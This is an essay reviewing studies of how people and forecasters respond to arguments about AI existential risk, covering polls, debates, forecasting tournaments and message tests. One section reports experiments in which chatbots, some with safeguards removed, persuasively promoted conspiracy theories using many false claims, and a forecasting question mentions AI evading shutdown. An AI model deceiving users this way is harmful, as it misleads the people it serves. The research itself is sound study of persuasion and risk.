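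The estimates show some other signs of discernment. The arguments that the two researchers considered weakest, such as one that AI systems are black boxes, also did roughly worst with the public. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control were the most effective, ahead of arguments about dangerous new agents. But if the researchers split the main round's participants evenly among the arguments, only about 45 people read each one, and on average nine people's answers went up and seven people's went down. Another 500 people could easily have produced a different ranking.

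Research on other subjects shows how large a difference to expect between strong and weak arguments. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, collected 30 meta-analyses that each compared two versions of a persuasive message. Across 13 studies, strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones by about 0.39 standard deviations. But the effect is not reliable, and a similar new study could plausibly find anything from a slight advantage for the weak argument to an advantage of nearly a full standard deviation for the strong one. The amount of evidence in a message made a slightly larger and more consistent difference.

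With 45 readers per argument, a poll has only about a 45% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 between two arguments. The AI Impacts poll would therefore probably have missed an ordinary degree of sensitivity to argument strength, so it can't show that the public doesn't respond to it.

### When a lower estimate is the sensible response

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. This surprised the researchers, because people who worry about AI often cite expert opinion. But a commenter on the poll pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on human extinction. Participants' estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who had guessed 24% and then learned that experts say 5% had a good reason to lower their estimate. Because the poll scored arguments by how far they raised estimates, this response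 counted against the argument, though it may be one of the more reasonable responses in the data.

Other responses were harder to explain. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose from buttons showing ranges such as 5–25%. People changed their answers much more often with the slider, perhaps because it's hard to hit the same point twice. People who used the buttons gave much lower initial estimates, and the researchers suspect that the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. They counted each range as roughly its geometric mean, so moving up one button, from 1–5% to 5–25%, counted as a rise of about nine points. An average rise of 1.3 points is small compared with these effects. The researchers call the poll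 "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful error checking.

It is also unclear how seriously people take the estimates they give. The commenter doubted that a typical person really expects a one in nine chance of extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27% of voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Those answers can be consistent, since a voter may think the danger is distant or that politicians can't do anything about it. But if people aren't committed to their estimates, a change of a few points after one argument may not mean much.

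### Arguments with the objections attached

In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, 40 people read arguments with counterarguments listed underneath. Of these, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen only about one time in 80. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

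A commenter called it embarrassing for humans that a few objections could reverse the result. That seems harsh, because readers who find the objections stronger than the argument ought to lower their estimates, and some may not have seen the objections before. We can't tell from the poll whether readers weighed the objections or just accepted the last thing they read. The commenter suggested adding a reply to each objection. If estimates then rose again, that would suggest readers were swayed by whatever came last. A better test would give some readers a strong objection and others a weak one, since only the strong one should lower estimates much if readers are weighing them.

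O'Keefe and Hoeken's collection also covers one-sided messages and two-sided messages, which mention the other side. Across 107 studies with about 20,000 participants, mentioning the other side made no difference to persuasion on average, but results varied widely. Outside advertising, messages that raise objections and refute them tend to persuade people more than one-sided messages do, and those that raise objections without refuting them tend to persuade people less. The objections in the AI Impacts poll had no replies, so this research would predict a drop.

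This also means a two-sided message can be unfair. As with prebunking, a campaigner can choose a weak objection to refute, and the audience may feel it has heard both sides.

In a live debate, the other side chooses its own arguments. In June 2023, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued at a Munk Debate, a Canadian public event, that AI research poses an existential threat. Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it doesn't. The audience voted before and after. Karl von Wendt reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that 92% had said they were open to changing their minds, but support for the motion fell only from 67% to 64%. The voting system failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. These net totals could also hide many people switching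 in opposite directions.

Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments and was puzzled that they didn't win. A reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell made the best points. Both had followed the subject closely and watched the same debate, so their disagreement shows how hard it would be to grade an audience on whether it recognised the better case.

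### Videos and headlines

Earlier research on AI risk messages often treated a rise in worry as success. The Existential Risk Observatory, which aims to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's existence, showed news articles and videos about AI risk to 500 American and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, so part of the rise may have come from participants answering the same question twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

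The Observatory also counted how many people became more aware of the risk. It recorded an effect if someone gave a higher percentage afterwards, and no effect if the percentage stayed the same or fell. By that rule, the main AI Impacts round would have raised awareness in 20% of its participants, and the 15% whose percentages fell would have been recorded as unaffected.

Videos raised estimates more than articles did, and readers of the study discussed why one CNN clip had done so well. One reader credited the scientific reputation of Stephen Hawking, who appeared in it, and another credited the writer James Barrat's smooth delivery. Either could be right, but neither explanation concerns the strength of the argument.

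Later studies have mostly used the same kind of measure. Noah Wilson reports that 52% of readers in a pilot study became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looks for the themes that best engage the public.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest randomised trials, three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less certain on a ten-point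 scale.

Random assignment and a control group make these experiments much better evidence of persuasion than the Observatory's study. They are weak evidence of how well people judge arguments, because a headline contains hardly any argument. In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, even though those headlines contained no evidence about such harms. This looks like a general rise in alarm about AI. However, the same effect was weaker in the third experiment and could have been chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

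The trials tested the fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that it does, and participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

### An evening at Harvard

A public talk gives people more to think about than a headline does. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised the case for about 13 minutes, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections. Audience questions followed. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

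About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies continue largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

| How much people had heard about the subject | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Average change |
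|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so a higher starting point didn't hold the experts back. Newcomers who reason well should move further than experts because more of what they hear is new to them, but newcomers would also move further if they were less able to notice what the speaker had left out. The survey can't separate the two explanations. The bottom row describes ten self-described experts, two of whom account for the whole drop. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the objection that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values.

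People also became more confident in their estimates. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among newcomers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of "greater clarity". Some increase is natural for people who had been guessing, but an hour's discussion is a weak reason to feel sure about a question when most of the evidence doesn't exist yet. A persuasive talk on the opposite side might have made the same people just as confident in a lower estimate.

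The audience was also unusual, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Their starting average was about three times the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though the assumption about unimpeded companies probably raised that average. There was no comparison group. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people impressed by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

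Specialists seem less likely to change their views. In the survey of AI experts described earlier, Field randomly assigned participants one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, including a sober excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention existential risk. Experts liked Russell's excerpt best, but none of the readings clearly changed their views. Field suggests that their worldviews are robust and that people may become defensive. However, only 87 experts reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

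### Chatbots that argue either way

Conversations with AI chatbots have changed people's minds much more than headlines or short texts have. The experiments that found this concern conspiracy theories and economics rather than AI risk, but the researchers know which beliefs are false, which is an advantage over studies of AI risk.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and a chatbot argued against it with facts and evidence. Their confidence in the belief fell. It made no significant difference whether the researchers had introduced the chatbot as an AI tool or as a human expert, which suggests people were responding to what it said.

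In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for the theory or against it.

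| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
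| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

Most of the chatbots could raise belief about as well as they could lower it. A fifth model in the study, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

People who talked to a debunking chatbot ended up with more accurate beliefs, but this doesn't mean that they had become better judges. Similar people who talked to a misleading chatbot moved about as far in the wrong direction, so whether a person ended up closer to the truth depended mainly on which chatbot they were randomly assigned. In the first two experiments, participants even rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and its information as newer, although the pooled ratings from all four experiments leaned slightly towards the debunking chatbot.

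The participants weren't necessarily being foolish, since they heard roughly a dozen checkable claims about the theory in a single conversation and had no practical way to check them as they went. Someone who takes apparent facts at face value will move towards the view of whoever supplies them. Even the truthful version of GPT-4o raised belief in the theories a little, by presenting accurate but suggestive facts without their context. A person would need domain knowledge to notice what was missing.

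After each misleading conversation, a second chatbot told the participant about the deception and corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. That is reassuring about the harm, and participants had good reason to distrust a chatbot that had just lied to them. But their beliefs still moved a long way in both directions in one sitting.

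Participants showed a few signs of discernment. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth, participants also drafted a social media post and said whether they would share it. The debunking chatbots cut the proportion who would publicly promote the theory by 24 percentage points, while no misleading chatbot raised it by more than 9. Some people may have found a false theory believable enough to entertain but not enough to promote publicly. Costello and colleagues think that concern for reputation may explain this, in which case people were being careful in public without judging the arguments any better.

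If two chatbots moved people's views on AI risk in opposite directions, nobody would know which one was misleading. Suppose 100 people all put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Fifty talk to a chatbot that stresses the danger and finish at 32%, and the other fifty talk to one that plays it down and finish at 8%. At least one group has probably moved away from the truth, but both might feel better informed, and an organisation that had run only one of the chatbots would probably report a success.

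Resisting persuasion isn't proof of good judgment either. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's head with a politician from that party. The warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Of the people who saw no warning, 34% fully reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw one.

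The people who read the warning wrote longer replies and argued back more. They ended up further from the economists' view than the people who had argued less, even though a teacher might have been pleased to see them questioning a source. The experiment didn't test whether the warning would also have protected them from bad arguments, because ChatGPT made only the economists' case.

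## Do skilled reasoners come to agree about AI risk?

Most of the people in these studies spent only a few minutes with an argument and had no way to check it. Superforecasters are much better placed to judge one. They have forecast accurately in tournaments, and most are generalists with no background in AI. If general reasoning skills could settle the dispute about AI risk, superforecasters and AI specialists who argued for long enough should reach similar estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has brought the two groups together twice, and they did not reach similar estimates either time.

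In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They had four months for discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

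When the institute published the results in July 2023, some readers thought the test was unfair. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had a dozen other questions to discuss. Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. By then the institute had run a smaller, more intensive study, designed partly to test objections like these.

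### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Carlsmith had also written his report there.

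Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on the case for worry and questioned AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

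Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' estimates never overlapped, and at the end the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%.

Even the five-point fall had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited evidence, saying they better understood how often other species died out after humans appeared.

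This kind of stubbornness also occurs in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. But those scholars could usually run an experiment together, and nobody can run one to test claims about the year 2100.

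### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. They found moderate evidence against the simplest, that the groups hadn't engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments was close to what the opponents wrote.

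For example, sceptics argued that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and concerned participants listed this among the sceptics' best points. One concerned participant also argued the reverse, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith and Soares had argued over the same issue, and in both cases the two sides understood it clearly but disagreed about what followed from it.

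A one-sentence summary is a modest test of understanding, and some participants complained that the other group had misread them. Still, 80 hours of reading and discussion is far more than any public course could require. If the median sceptic was still missing something after that, a public campaign is unlikely to teach it.

### Questions that could change their minds

A second possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that would resolve by then. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising.

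Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The figures fit together like this:

(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The average of the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the current estimate, because someone who expected the news to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already. So if one answer would move the estimate a lot, either that answer is unlikely or the other answer would also move it a lot, in the opposite direction. Here there is an 80% chance that the estimate will move by less than five points.

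Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative each question was by comparing it with an infallible oracle that would reveal whether AI would cause the catastrophe. The question above was about 5% as informative as the oracle, which was typical of the best question for each concerned participant. The best question for each sceptic was typically about 10% as informative. The table gives the median forecasts for some of the questions. Before considering any of them, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%.

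| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
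| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

The question in the top row, which narrowed the gap between the groups most, asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find those abilities in the most advanced systems. The report gives the example of a sceptic, Blake, who puts the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, who puts it at 22.9%. If testers find the abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will hardly change, so they will disagree more. If testers don't find them, Yael's will fall to 19.4%. Weighting each result by its probability, the researchers expect the gap to shrink by only about one percentage point, mostly because of the cases where testers don't find the abilities.

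Several popular topics of debate made no difference to the median person in either group. They included whether AI would speed up American economic growth, whether the government would require testing before release, and whether Democrats and Republicans would divide over AI.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters did, and concerned participants would become much less worried if alignment researchers did. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it wouldn't affect their estimate at all. One explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly expect peers they trust to change their minds for good reasons, though some may just want to fit in. Either way, highly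 skilled reasoners, like laypeople, still have to decide which experts to believe.

### The same danger on different timetables

The groups agreed more when the researchers asked about longer periods and a wider range of harms. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar forecasts, over a thousand years, for a set of very bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

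| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| A very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the periods don't add up to the total.)

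The sceptics thought AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about when AI will become dangerous. But nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and people may settle on 30% or 40% for a distant question because those figures sound cautious.

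The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. Killing everyone is very hard, so that definition might have made the sceptics seem less worried than they were. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%. Some sceptics didn't find 1% reassuring, and one wrote that the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance as for a 25% chance.

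### How far to trust a chain of reasoning

The remaining explanation was that the groups had broader differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted real demonstrations of danger.

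This difference is clearest in the forecasts about a theoretical solution to alignment. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance. If it were found, the concerned group would lower its risk estimate from 25% to 2%, but the sceptics would keep theirs the same because the theoretical problem hadn't worried them in the first place.

Both attitudes have some merit. A long argument fails if one necessary step fails, and plausible stories about the future often turn out to be wrong. But waiting for a demonstration is safe only if people can survive the first clear one and learn from it. Critical thinking courses teach students to follow an argument and to check base rates, but they can't teach them how much weight to give each when the argument predicts something that has never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute lists as an open question whether people who trust theoretical arguments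 forecast better or worse than people who don't.

### Disagreement about causes

Such differences could still come from values, if worried people cared more about future generations. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of the dispute in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews with scientists and technologists. Their revised analysis covers episodes up to March 2026.

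They used AI models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones. The models then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests. In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The models looked for the root of each conflict, a disagreement that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

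| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and expects good AI systems to protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says that an existential failure would leave no second chance.

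The figure for values is low partly because hardly any podcast guest would defend extinction. In the smaller debate about AI companions, value judgments made up about a third of the disagreements. The analysis also doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because it records the premises people state but not why they believe them. Someone who wanted AI to be safe would still defend that conclusion with claims about how AI works. The results are consistent with the adversarial collaboration, where participants also disagreed mainly about how AI and society would behave. Evidence could reduce such disagreements about causes and forecasts.

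### Who forecast AI progress better

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which provided an early test of each group's way of thinking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

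| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
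| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This favours domain knowledge, but the four results all reflect the rapid improvement of AI models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate tests. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts' expectation of faster change, which served them better on AI, hurt them on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

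Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the best forecasters were about as worried as the rest. This result is weaker than it sounds because most participants were good forecasters, and a correlation is hard to find when people differ so little in skill. Also, 38 questions are too few to separate good forecasters from slightly better ones very well.

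The superforecasters' poor forecasts about AI don't prove that their estimate of extinction risk is too low. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI by 2100, and their doubts were mostly about what would happen next. But some of them had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become that dangerous, and this argument is weaker if AI is developing faster than they thought.

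### Revising forecasts in 2026

People who have been wrong about AI can still update their views well in response to new developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists used a scale devised by Nate Silver to rate the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

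According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters raised their average rating from 7.50 to 7.89 over nine months, while experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. This cut the gap between the two groups by about half. The public's average barely changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

The superforecasters had the most reason to change their ratings because they had underestimated AI before, and they changed them in the direction that recent progress supported. This is some evidence that skilled forecasters revise their beliefs more readily than other people do. But individual ratings moved in both directions, by more than the averages suggest. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered twice, about 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Some superforecasters may also have changed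 their ratings because they knew what the experts thought, and nobody can score the ratings until 2040.

The revisions may have been too small. Panellists also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that one model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

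People can expect AI to have a large impact without being more worried about it, since electricity and agriculture had large impacts and weren't disasters. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. But superforecasters and experts were more pessimistic than the public about serious but limited harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts seem to agree fairly well about how AI will develop and the more ordinary damage it may do, but they disagree about whether it could destroy humanity.

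### Does skill fail, or does the evidence run out?

Reasoning skill clearly helped on the tournament's shorter-term questions, where a sample of the educated public scored at about the third percentile of the superforecasters and experts. The participants in the adversarial collaboration could also explain views they rejected, which many people can't do. Skill may still not help with questions about existential risk, on which nobody gets feedback.

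Karger and colleagues suggest this may be because people stop testing their beliefs and look for confirming evidence when they know that nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. That difference alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because their case is about systems that don't exist yet. But they also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long term, which could be checked.

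Alternatively, the evidence may allow reasonable people to disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they started from identical beliefs. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. The sceptics and the concerned group started from very different beliefs, so their disagreement doesn't mean that either group was irrational. Lohn's brief for CSET also supports this reading, since most of what would decide the matter is still unknown.

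But if the evidence is that thin, the sceptics' confidence is hard to justify. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% thinks there is a one in 20 chance that the concerned group's 25% is right. Their overall estimate should then be (0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 25%), or about 1.3%. The median sceptic finished at 0.12%, which by the same calculation implies less than a one in 1,000 chance that the concerned group was right. The concerned group's estimate should change much less, proportionally. Someone at 25% who gives the sceptics a one in 20 chance of being right should come down only to about 24%. The group's median fell further than that, though mostly for other reasons.

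Sceptics could reply that they had no reason to give the concerned group's figure even that much weight, because the organisers had picked its members for being worried. The organisers had also picked the sceptics for their views, and most of them had already spent four months arguing in the tournament without raising their estimates above 1%. A study of people chosen for opposite and settled opinions can't show how much skilled reasoners in general disagree.

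The second reading seems closer to the truth, with that reservation about confidence. Skill helped people understand the dispute and forecast the parts of it that resolve soon, but it didn't help them judge how much to trust a theory about something unprecedented. Most of the questions from the 2023 study resolve in 2030. If one group has been mostly right by then, that will be a reason to trust it more about 2100, though the two groups may disagree about how much more.

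## What the evidence implies for awareness campaigns

Organisations are already running awareness campaigns about AI, though it won't be clear until 2030 which forecasters were right. Some want to make people more worried about AI, or less. Others want support for a policy, such as a ban on superintelligence or lighter rules for developers. A campaign could also try to help people judge the arguments for themselves, but even if it did this well, it might seem to have failed if it were measured by changes in worry or policy support.

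In the AI Impacts poll, learning that experts put the risk at about 5% gave many people good reason to lower their estimates. They ended up knowing more, but the result would have been a setback for an organisation that wanted to raise worry. Good teaching could also raise worry. A person who dismissed the whole subject because of the chimpanzee analogy may take it more seriously after reading Carlsmith.

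Worry and policy support also don't always go together, as the responses of Trump voters asked about a pause showed. A parent may support safety testing because of what chatbots do to children, without ever having considered extinction. At the Harvard talk described earlier, the share of people who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The organisers had clearly raised concern, but their survey had no questions with right or wrong answers, so it can't show whether anyone's judgment improved.

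### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

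Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well however they were worded. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This test ranks messages by their appeal, and people didn't judge whether a message was true or well argued. A false claim that AI will abolish most jobs by next summer might easily beat a true one about the limits of safety tests. The ranking also puts some theme last even if all six move people a great deal, and it doesn't record whether anyone signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist. The test also took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, so messages about extinction might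 do better now.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise. They hope the resulting pressure will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that it could lead only to shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

Their advice shows how mobilising people can conflict with helping them judge the risks. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, including the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that such stories lead people to think these deaths are more common than they may be. Critical thinking courses teach people to correct this mistake by checking base rates. A campaign that depends on the mistake may win a good law, but it will leave its audience with a less accurate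 idea of the risks.

### Why pilot results look so good

Wilson ran a pilot in which 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned. But Wilson didn't measure their concern beforehand or include a comparison group, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the author wants. When AI Impacts asked people for an estimate both before and after they read an argument, only 20% raised it. The texts and questions differed, so the gap between 79% and 20% doesn't measure exaggeration exactly, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own accounts of how much they changed. Wilson also found no significant difference between the four texts, so the pilot doesn't show which argument works best.

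*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a better design. Participants answer the same questions before and after reading one of five packets of articles. The "Doomsday" packet stresses severe risks to society, and the researchers can compare its readers with people who read something calmer.

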